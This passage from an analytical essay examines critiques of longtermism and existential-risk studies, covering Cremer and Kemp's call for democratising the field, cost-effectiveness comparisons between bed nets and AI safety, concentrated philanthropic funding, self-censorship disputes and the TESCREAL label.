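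But this person would sacrifice a billion people only if doing so cut the risk of extinction by at least about one percentage point. By Bostrom's figures, a cut many orders of magnitude smaller would justify the sacrifice. Cremer and Kemp say in the paper that moral views opposing extinction don't all have the same practical implications, and they are right about sacrifices this extreme.

Other commenters said that a specialist field need not mirror public opinion. One suggested a division of labour in which each moral outlook has most influence over the matters it cares about most, so longtermists would be over-represented in work on extinction. Others pointed out that majorities have often been badly wrong, as they were about slavery, and that the scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are not representative of humanity either.

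Cremer and Kemp answer in the paper that the field's scholars also seek influence over governments, and that experts need strong arguments for dismissing the public's moral intuitions. The comparison with the climate panel also supports their case. Governments approve the summaries of the panel's reports line by line, and the panel avoids telling them which policies to adopt, whereas existential-risk studies has no such check. A division of labour works for research but not for a measure such as worldwide surveillance, which would affect people of every outlook.

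A third complaint was that the paper covers too much and asserts more than it argues. Cremer replied in the discussion that she and Kemp needed this breadth because the problems are connected. She added that they cited published work for many points, and that no other paper in the field has to answer every possible objection. She also said they were pointing out open questions and hidden assumptions in the techno-utopian approach, not arguing against it.

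That last reply is hard to accept, since Cremer and Kemp call the approach "too morally unrepresentative, methodologically flawed, and risky" to rely on and encourage researchers to revise or abandon it. The critics also have a point about assertion. Cremer and Kemp base much of their case that democracy improves judgement on Hong and Page's result, but they present it in a few sentences, without its conditions or Thompson's criticism.

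The hardest objection for Cremer and Kemp is that future people cannot vote. If extinction is bad largely because of the lives it would prevent, a vote among people alive today leaves out most of those with something at stake. One commenter thought this made their position undemocratic in its own way. Cremer and Kemp suggest asking existing people what future they want, but they propose no way to represent those who come later.

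Assemblies can partly address this. In 2015 organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to plan the town's future as if they were living there in 2060, and these groups favoured more ambitious long-term projects than the others did. But people actually living in 2060 could not correct them. A transhumanist and an admirer of village life could both claim to speak for people in the year 3000, and nobody could show which was right.

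### The version of 2024

Cremer and Kemp republished the paper in 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by SJ Beard and Tom Hobson. The main argument and the four recommendations are the same. Their definition of existential ethics now explicitly covers how societies should be organised in the present, as well as humanity's potential in the far future. They also put some claims more strongly in a new box of highlights. In the 2021 abstract they wrote that existing approaches "perhaps even run the risk of increasing harm", but in the box they write that the field currently poses a high level of response risk, meaning that its remedies could do more harm than good. They still support the argument from representation with the figure of 23.6 per cent, although Bourget and Chalmers had by then published the results of their 2020 survey.

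## Longtermism and justice for people alive today, from 2021

From 2021, several critics accused longtermists of putting living people last. They usually combined three complaints: that longtermism ranks present people too low, that it ignores the institutions that cause poverty and danger, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm happening now. Each complaint needs its own evidence. For example, a survey of newspaper readers might show whether talk of extinction distracts them, but not whether a donor should prefer a malaria patient to people who do not yet exist.

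Torres made the complaint about ranking most forcefully, in a short book and in essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*, all published in 2021. Torres argued that anyone who accepts Bostrom's arithmetic could excuse almost any harm to living people if it seemed to protect the future. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield (2021) conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were sound but denied that they applied to newer work by Ord, Greaves and MacAskill.

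### The case for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give the most careful version of that newer work. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. The decisions they have in mind are how to spend money on doing good and which career to choose. Their benchmark for helping present people is mosquito nets, which they estimate save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare nets with three ways of protecting the future, using three estimates of how many people are still to come:

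| Lives saved per $100 | If 10²⁴ people are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Mosquito nets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The last column assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species. It only partly supports defenders, who often say that the argument works even in that case. Nets beat asteroid detection easily and health systems narrowly. Only AI safety does better than nets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for that row. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that a billion dollars would prevent one such catastrophe in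 a hundred. If humanity instead kept the same population for the billion years that the Earth should stay habitable, all three would beat nets, asteroid detection only narrowly.

Greaves and MacAskill also limit their claim to the next dollar spent in a world that spends very little on the far future, and they are unsure whether it would hold if a tenth of world income already went there. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from an expansive kind, under which effects on the far future determine nearly every choice. A government that accepted only the minimal kind might spend its next billion on preventing pandemics and still plan school meals around the needs of hungry children.

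Greaves and MacAskill directly answer Torres's fear that longtermism could excuse harm. They argue that people have a duty to do what is best for the far future when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and the action breaks no serious moral rule. In their view, good long-term results could not have justified the guillotine in the French Revolution, because serious prohibitions hold even when a great deal is at stake, and because France could have become a democracy without the Terror.

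This protects people from being killed for the sake of the future, but not from being left to die. Kieran Setiya's *The New Moral Mathematics* (2022) describes a choice between saving a million people today and cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million, when at least eight trillion future lives are at stake. The cut is worth at least eight million lives in expectation, so a utilitarian longtermist should choose it and let the million die.

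Some philosophers, following T. M. Scanlon, hold that tiny benefits to each of a vast number of people cannot outweigh a great loss to one. On this view, a child's death from malaria matters more than giving each future person a minute chance of benefiting. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a British soldier in the Second World War also did very little for any one person, but may still have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that their examples may differ from a donor's choice, because the soldier did not pass up the chance to save many identified people. But a donor who buys bed nets cannot identify the children they will save either, so the concession helps the critics less than it seems to. It would help them more if the choice were between future people and patients already in a particular hospital.

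### Saving lives in rich and poor countries

The passage that critics quote most often comes from *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), a doctoral thesis by the American philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead starts from what he calls ripple effects. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child benefits, but so do the parents, who gain free time, and later the people who buy what the grown child produces. If such effects continue for generations, they could matter more than the cure itself.

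Beckstead observed that richer countries innovate more and have more productive workers. He therefore found it more plausible that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. Torres called this claim white supremacist.

Beckstead writes that by ordinary humanitarian standards the two lives count about equally, and says only that the ripple effects "may" differ. He considers only good and bad consequences, deliberately leaving out justice and special obligations. He also says he is not highly confident in the thesis's main claim. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Alice Crary quotes a note he added later, in which he denies that lives in rich countries are "intrinsically more valuable" and says it is generally best for public health to put worse-off countries first. Crary's summary of Beckstead's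 original passage omits "other things being equal", but she is right that the note does not withdraw the passage's reasoning.

Nothing in Beckstead's career suggests that he wanted to move money from poor patients to rich ones. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, a 2013 MIRI interview, describes him as a former director of research at Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. He had also worked for GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose figures Greaves and MacAskill use for bed nets.

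His defenders add that other things are never equal, because saving a life costs far more in a rich country. If it costs $1 million there and $4,000 in a poor country, the ripple effects of saving the life in the rich country would have to be 250 times as large to make up the difference. That margin is less safe than it sounds, because average income in the United States is more than a hundred times that in Malawi, so anyone who measured ripple effects by income would already have almost half the required ratio.

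Sometimes the costs are nearly equal as well. In early 2021 a dose of Covid-19 vaccine cost about the same to make wherever it was sent, and rich countries had reserved more than half of the supply. Someone who considered only innovation and output might have approved of this. A longtermist could object that new variants spread among the unvaccinated, or that such inequality causes conflict. But these arguments, too, make a poor patient's claim to the vaccine depend on how others would benefit. In his note, Beckstead denies that some lives are worth more in themselves, but he leaves open whether a person's usefulness should affect their chance of rescue.

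### The institutions behind poverty and risk

Crary, who teaches philosophy at the New School in New York, criticised effective altruism in 2021 before turning to longtermism. Her main objection would stand even if longtermists gave present people much more weight. It begins with what critics of effective altruism call the institutional critique, which the economist Angus Deaton and the political philosopher Iason Gabriel put forward in 2015. Effective altruists compare individual measures, such as a medicine or a teaching method, by the welfare each produces per dollar. The critics say this does not address the causes of poverty and weakens the political bodies that might challenge them.

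Effective altruists have answered that they could evaluate political movements by the same method. Crary replies that the method itself is flawed. Effective altruists try to judge welfare from no particular standpoint so that they can compare it across countries, species and centuries. In her view, nobody can recognise a systematic injustice that way, because doing so requires knowing how the arrangement arose and whom it serves. She also rejects Singer's proposal to play down extinction and go back to fighting poverty, because he would still measure good in the same way.

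This goes too far as a claim about what utilitarians can see. John Stuart Mill, one of the most famous utilitarians, brought a petition for women's suffrage to Parliament in 1866 and wrote a book against the legal subjection of wives. Crary could say that Mill relied on the history of marriage and on what women told him, not on a calculation. If so, a longtermist could do the same, and her objection is to how most longtermists work rather than to anything they must believe.

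Crary has better evidence in what Ord and MacAskill write about climate change. By her account, they consider cleaner energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, all of which leave the present economy much as it is. MacAskill says that companies such as Shell need to go out of business, but he recommends donating to effective charities to achieve this. Crary dismisses his talk of systemic change as empty. But whether such donations can change an industry is a factual question, and she does not examine the charities' record.

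The design of shelters shows that concern for humanity can leave open which people survive. Since the 1960s Switzerland has required builders to provide shelter places, and it now has about nine million, roughly enough for every resident. The United States government secretly built a bunker for members of Congress and some of their staff, about 1,100 people in all, under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia. Most other Americans had at best a basement marked as a fallout shelter.

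If the only aim is for humanity to survive, there is little reason to prefer the Swiss plan. A few thousand survivors with the right skills might be enough, and millions more shelter places would save millions of people but add little to humanity's odds of survival. A total utilitarian would count those millions, but would still fund anything that lowered the risk of extinction slightly more. The same problem arises in recovery plans, where somebody has to decide who gets stored food and fuel first, and in risk budgets that score each project only by how much it reduces the chance of extinction. Greaves and MacAskill do not propose bunkers for officials, but the only thing in their comparison of lives per $100 that would favour the Swiss places over the American ones is the number of people who would die in the war itself.

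### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The complaint about attention has mostly concerned artificial intelligence. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", such as biased decisions and misinformation. Huw Price, who helped found the Cambridge centre, replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that good regulation has to deal with both. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He also thought *Nature* lacked the expertise to dismiss the warnings of leading computer scientists, as he believed it had. His principle is a good reason to investigate an unlikely danger, but it does not determine how much of a limited budget that danger should get. Price accepts that people with finite time and money have to choose.

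Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether such stories change what people worry about in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried participants more.

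This survey result is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that fear of one danger crowds out fear of another. But a participant can say she is very worried about both without giving anything up, while a legislature has a fixed number of days in session and a foundation that funds one laboratory cannot give the same money to another. Showing people a headline is also a weak substitute for years of lobbying, and members of the public do not write bills. An experiment in which participants had to divide a sum of money between the two kinds of harm would test the complaint better, though it still would not measure what officials do.

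In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at companies and governments instead. They divided the complaint into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, more power for technology executives over policy, company messaging focused on the future, and laws aimed at future systems. For each, they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

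They found little support for the causal claims. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and oil, have also dominated policy debates, usually by downplaying dangers. They also note that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They grant that there may be some distraction. For instance, a company could spend time removing biased material from its training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

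Risto Uuk, one of the group, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, so a sceptical reader may want to check the group's examples. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI as proof that politicians still dealt with bias and fraud, but that example lost much of its force when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Californian example has grown stronger, because the legislature has since passed both a law that makes the largest developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks and one that requires safeguards on companion chatbots. Newsom signed them in the autumn of 2025. Nobody can know what else the legislature might have passed without the debate about extinction.

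Longtermists do, however, openly try to redirect donors and students. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate called Adam, who can train as a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and conclude that AI safety seems better. If Adam takes their advice, a poor country has one fewer economist.

### Where present and future interests coincide

Longtermists often reply that much of what protects the future also helps people now. Singer similarly says that helping people out of poverty and into education may be as good for the future as anything else, and is worth doing anyway. Greaves and MacAskill say that bed nets could turn out to be the best way to help the far future, but that it would be a suspicious coincidence if the same measure were also best for people today. The longtermist reply therefore needs testing case by case.

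Spending on health systems can help people alive today and also prepare a country for future epidemics. In 2014 Nigeria stopped an Ebola outbreak after 20 cases, partly because it could use the staff and emergency centre of its campaign to protect children from polio.

Greaves and MacAskill's figures support the same conclusion. On their smallest estimate of the future, the $250 billion programme against biological threats, whose cost-effectiveness Thorstad later recalculated, would save about 45 million future lives in expectation. The same money would save 62.5 million people if bed nets continued to save one life for every $4,000 spent. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so the nets would have to prevent every malaria death for a century. The programme against biological threats would match the nets if it also saved 17 million people from ordinary disease over the same period,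 slightly more than Covid-19 killed in two years. Someone who cares only about the present and someone who cares mainly about the future could both support the programme, although they might disagree about whether to build clinics or secure laboratories first.

AI safety is harder to reconcile with the needs of the poor. A billion dollars spent on bed nets would save 250,000 people. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, the same sum spent on AI safety would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, which in expectation would save 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today. Counting only those people, nets would save about three times as many lives. If future people are also counted, even using the smallest estimate of their number, AI safety would save about 4,000 times as many lives as nets.

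The conflict depends on the assumed risk, however. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of AI researchers with a median risk estimate of 5 per cent, fifty times the figure they use. If that estimate is right, and a billion dollars spent on AI safety still prevents one catastrophe in a hundred, the spending would save four million people alive today in expectation and would be the better choice for them as well. The two sides would then agree, but their agreement would depend on the 5 per cent risk and the one-in-a-hundred effect, neither of which anybody has been able to check.

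No such adjustment helps the case for hospice care. Beckstead says it does predictable good in the short run but arguably has much smaller ripple effects than improving people's computers. A nurse who eases a dying man's pain does almost nothing for anyone in the year 3000, whatever the risk of extinction. A longtermist can still want the hospice to stay open, but for reasons of justice or obligation, which Beckstead set aside.

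## Who funds the field and who works in it, from 2021

Most of the money for existential-risk studies comes from a few very rich people. Donors decide whether to fund a hospice or an AI laboratory, however philosophers rank the two.

In December 2021 Cremer and Kemp made a rough tally of the field's funding. The main donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By then it had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks, though some of the AI money was unrelated to existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, as well as money from Elon Musk, who had also given the $10 million that started the Future of Life Institute. Cremer and Kemp meant these figures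 only to indicate where the money came from, and did not calculate any donor's share.

### The main donors now

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

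Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each main donor gives to AI safety. Manifund runs a platform for these grants and is included in the list.

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
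| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Eight others (two give no figure for 2025) | $32 million | $238 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving's share of the listed funding was about 72 per cent in 2025 and should be about 54 per cent in 2026. Both figures are rough because the list covers only AI safety and some money appears twice when one donor gives to another. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for a new organisation, Resolution, slightly more than all the other listed donors combined gave in 2025.

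Much of the expected fall in Coefficient Giving's share depends on the OpenAI Foundation. Without the foundation, the share in 2026 would be 62 per cent. By the start of November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it had described in June. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so this new donor is not independent.

Moskovitz's money also reaches researchers through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund used to distribute only Jaan Tallinn's money, which made it an alternative to Coefficient Giving. In 2026 Moskovitz became its second donor and supplied $29 million of the $63 million in its main round.

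Before it changed its name, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and the couple's foundation were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want no single donor to supply most of their budget, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to help with this. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that other donors had supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, a total that includes funding for work on malaria and farm animals.

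Large new donations may soon change these proportions. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with Berger, cites an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. Berger said he had basically no idea how much of this his organisation would receive. With this money, the field would depend less on one couple and more on people who became rich by building AI. By default, Coefficient Giving donates its own shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports, but an Anthropic employee who donates through the organisation can still own Anthropic shares.

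### FTX and the Future of Humanity Institute

For a few months in 2022 the field had a second donor of similar size. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched its Future Fund that February, with Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an adviser. By September the fund had committed about $160 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Many researchers never received the money FTX had promised them, and some organisations paid back what they had received.

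The fall in total funding is hard to measure. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) at first reported a steady decline in effective altruist grants since 2022, but its author no longer stood by this after readers supplied missing data. One reader calculated from the original figures that longtermist grants fell by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Coefficient Giving has since replaced the lost sum several times over. The loss of choice between donors lasted longer. By the summer of 2023, researchers whom Open Philanthropy turned down could no longer apply to another donor of comparable size, as they could a year earlier.

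The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The freeze began two years before FTX collapsed and three years before Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996, so neither event could have caused it, though either might have made the faculty less willing to lift it. The ban on fundraising also suggests that some donors were willing to give.

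### How money can shape research

Donors can shift the apparent balance of opinion in a field by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose that 50 researchers worry mainly about AI and 50 about nuclear winter. A donor who shares the first worry funds 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Four-fifths of those working in the field now think AI is the greater danger. A government adviser who asks them will find near-consensus, although the original 100 were evenly divided.

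Funding has moved towards AI. In Cremer and Kemp's tally, Open Philanthropy had given twice as much to AI as to biosecurity. By 2025 it was giving more than five times as much, though the categories may not match exactly. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86 per cent of its $34 million to AI that year and 7 per cent to biosecurity.

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how people could eat after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter. In an appeal for donations, ALLFED wrote that since 2024 most donors interested in catastrophic risk had shifted the vast majority of their efforts to AI and to biological risks that AI might increase. ALLFED has had to shrink sharply. Yet four of the ten most prolific authors on existential and global catastrophic risk are connected with it, according to ALLFED, which cites a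 review of the field's publications that its own team helped to write. ALLFED has a reason to stress its losses when asking for money, and publishing many papers does not prove that they are useful. Still, the field's funding and its published research clearly have different priorities.

A reader of the funding data added that the Cambridge centre and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had also shrunk. The author replied that Open Philanthropy's grants outside AI had stayed at about the level of the previous five years. Both claims could be true if most of those grants went to laboratories and biosecurity groups. A few smaller donors have other priorities, such as Founders Pledge, which helps pay for unofficial talks on nuclear stability between Americans, Chinese and Russians. Its donors put $10.8 million into its catastrophic-risk programme in 2025.

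None of this shows that the donors chose badly. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2021, which is a good reason to spend more on making them safe. But Coefficient Giving could not tell whether it was spending too much on this from the opinions of the researchers it funds, because it chose many of them partly for their interest in AI.

Choosing whom to fund and hire can have the same effect. In January 2023 about ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, published a long essay called *Doing EA Better*. They complained that funders and employers looked for "value-aligned" applicants, which in practice meant people who accepted longtermism, utilitarianism and the techno-utopian approach. They gave little evidence beyond their own experience, but the way Coefficient Giving finds its grantees makes the complaint plausible. According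 to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's staff usually seek out projects instead of waiting for applications, and this favours people they already know. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Fast decisions are valuable in an emergency but leave little time for anyone to object. For example, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety twelve days after the first conversation.

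### The dispute over self-censorship

Cremer wrote in the Forum post announcing "Democratising Risk" that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She said some reviewers had tried to stop them from publishing, and senior scholars had told them privately that criticizing the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she did not know whether this fear was justified.

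The funders replied in the same discussion. MacAskill wrote that he was sorry to hear of her experience and offered to help pay for in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Beckstead wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his funding decisions. Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had warned the authors had not spoken for it.

These answers do not contradict Cremer's account, because she described what scholars feared and the funders described what they would do. Even if both accounts were true, some scholars would still have kept quiet. *Doing EA Better* accepted that the funders were sincere but was still published anonymously. A funder who never punishes criticism may also decide that a particular critic has poor judgement, and the critic cannot tell from a rejection letter whether the reason was poor judgement or the criticism itself.

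Several critics have had money or support since then. Thorstad wrote *High risk, low reward* at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which relied heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy. Cremer, posting on the Forum as CarlaZoeC, said that people in the movement had so far been kind to her since publication, and that FTX had been interested in funding several projects she cared about. In 2022 the movement held a contest for criticism of itself and awarded more than $100,000 in prizes.

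The organisers of effective altruism's criticism contest gave top prizes to technical work such as a review of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model. A pseudonymous entry that warned about conflicts of interest and Bankman-Fried's money won nothing, and FTX collapsed a few months later. *Doing EA Better* uses this example to argue that the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, which proposes technical improvements, and resists "deep" criticism of its leaders and basic assumptions. One contest is weak evidence for that, since most entries won nothing, but the judges did pass over an important warning.

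Donors sometimes consider what applicants say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew a grant recommendation because it found some of the recipient's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It did not present the withdrawal as a response to criticism of donors or of longtermism, so the case has little bearing on Cremer's complaint, though it may still make nervous applicants wary of voicing such criticism.

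Comparing the success rate of known critics with that of similar applicants would be a fairer test than listing funded critics, but there are few critics to count. If 40 per cent of comparable applicants got a grant and only 4 of 20 critics did, critics would be succeeding at half the normal rate. Yet a funder who treated critics like everybody else would fund four or fewer of them about one time in twenty by chance. An experiment could avoid this problem by having grant-makers score a large number of proposals, with some versions identical except that they included the applicant's published criticism of the funder. Neither method would reveal papers that researchers were afraid to write. To learn about those, someone independent would have to ask researchers in confidence what they had decided not to publish, and why.

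### Who does the research

Nobody has a complete list of existential-risk researchers, and each available sample covers a different group. Of the roughly 3,500 people who answered the 2022 effective altruism survey, about two-thirds were men, three-quarters were white, and half lived in the United States or Britain. Computer science, mathematics, economics and philosophy were among the most common subjects of study. But most people in the movement do not research existential risk, and researchers outside the movement may have no reason to fill in the survey.

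*The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2025), the review that ALLFED cites and Kemp co-wrote, looked at the field's publications instead. It found 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk. Most of the research came from the United States and Britain, women were heavily under-represented, and a small group of authors wrote much of it. The sample includes critics of the field, because they use its terms, but leaves out nuclear scientists who do not use them.

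The gender gap looks less unusual when compared with those in other academic fields. In the United States, women earn roughly a quarter of doctorates in computer science and a third of those in philosophy. A field that recruited equally from the two would be about 29 per cent women, close to the share in the effective altruism survey. This suggests that the gap comes from the disciplines the field recruits from. Women earn more than half of American doctorates in biology and public health, so recruiting more epidemiologists would probably raise the share of women even if nothing else changed.

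Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the culture of the AI safety community in a 2024 article in *First Monday*. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that these reinforce one another. For example, a student might find the subject through a forum, take a job recommended by a careers adviser in the movement, and then do research that cites the movement's own forecasts. Ahmed and her colleagues interpreted practices and did not count researchers, so their article cannot show how many people follow this path. It is most relevant to AI safety, the best-funded part of the field, and much less relevant to work such as modelling volcanic winters.

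Funders that invite criticism through prize competitions still control the terms. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and it chose the questions and the judges.

The field has also spread beyond Britain and North America. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales works on catastrophic risks for Spanish-speaking countries, and with ALLFED it studied how Argentina could feed itself if smoke or ash blocked sunlight. Because of its location, Argentina might be one of the few countries still exporting food after a large war in the northern hemisphere. In Nairobi, the ILINA Program trains African researchers in AI governance and safety. Manifund lists the Singapore AI Safety Hub among the grantees of the Astralis Foundation, which funds similar work in China and elsewhere in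 Asia.

These groups are small, and most still need money from Europe or North America. A researcher connected with ALLFED reports that the Observatorio has had to focus almost entirely on AI. If that is right, the field gained researchers in new countries but directed them to the same subject as everyone else.

### What became of the reforms

Cremer had called in her Forum post for breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, publishing how funders reach decisions and giving more people control over grants. One commenter asked who was supposed to break up a private foundation. The question is fair because Moskovitz and Tuna can legally give their money to whomever they like, and reformers can only try to persuade them.

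*Doing EA Better* turned some of these ideas into more practical proposals, including small trials in which members would allocate funds collectively, and lotteries among applications that passed a basic check. Hong and Page's result about diverse groups gives the trials only limited support. Lotteries need less theory to justify them, because they would make sense if grant-makers can recognise a bad proposal but cannot reliably rank the good ones. The British Academy has awarded its small research grants this way since 2022.

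Cremer took her list of reforms to MacAskill before FTX collapsed. By her account, he said he was busy and would pass it to his team, and she never heard from them. After the collapse, she rejected the demand that critics prove their reforms would have prevented it, since a measure can reduce a risk without removing it. Better protection might have encouraged someone who distrusted Bankman-Fried to speak up, but nobody can know.

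Some funders have since let more people choose grants. Twelve part-time recommenders advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. Lightcone Commons, launched that year, has fifteen evaluators and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made more than 1,200 grants averaging about $7,000. However, some of the money still comes from Moskovitz, who can stop providing it. He is a donor to the first two schemes, and Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025.

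Sharing grant decisions with evaluators can change the outcome. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to give $2–4 million through its "Freedom" track in 2026, but evaluators recommended $31 million in grants. The process also caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and the fund did not make some of the recommended grants.

Transparency has improved unevenly. Manifund publishes its proposals and grants. Coefficient Giving maintains a public database, but in November 2026 it still did not include the $160 million grant for Resolution, which the organisation had already announced. No major donor to the field is known to have tried awarding grants by lottery. One per cent of Coefficient Giving's expected AI spending in 2026 would provide $10 million for a trial, enough for 100 grants of $100,000. A few years later, independent reviewers could compare the results with those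 of 100 grants that its staff had picked from the same pool.

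## The TESCREAL label and whether it fits, from 2023

Cremer and Kemp's "techno-utopian approach" joins three ideas. In 2023 Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, proposed a broader label, TESCREAL, for seven movements and beliefs that they think lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The acronym saved space in a paper they were drafting on the subject, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024, because they had found that they could hardly mention anyone without listing half a dozen affiliations. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Truthdig's transcript of a live event, Torres said that Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, had helped to found longtermism and was close to both Rationalists and effective altruists.

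| Part | Central idea | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond present human biology | Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit, guided by free markets and not by governments | California, around 1990 |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people, and history will change abruptly | Books by Ray Kurzweil and others |
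| Cosmism (modern) | Posthuman and digital minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto of 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | The website LessWrong, from 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Oxford, around 2010 |
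| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Oxford, late 2010s |

Gebru and Torres claim that the seven TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics, that the same people move among them, that these people share a vision of the future, and that this vision drives the race to build AGI. Each claim needs different evidence. Tracing the ideologies' origins can support the first, but it isn't evidence for the last.

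### Descent from eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve human heredity. Gebru and Torres divide it into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper by Jaiswal (2025). First-wave eugenicists, following the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, tried to change who had children. The second wave emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation.

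Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. This is good evidence that modern transhumanism partly descends from the eugenics movement, and Torres says scholars do not dispute the connection.

Descent from eugenics is harder to trace through the rest of the acronym. Effective altruism owes much more to Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries must help famine victims. Torres ties Singer to eugenics through *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), in which he and Helga Kuhse defended infanticide for some severely disabled newborns. Many disabled people find that argument abhorrent. But Kuhse and Singer wrote about the prospects of a particular child and its family, not the heredity of a population, so the book is better evidence of a discriminatory attitude than of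 descent from eugenics.

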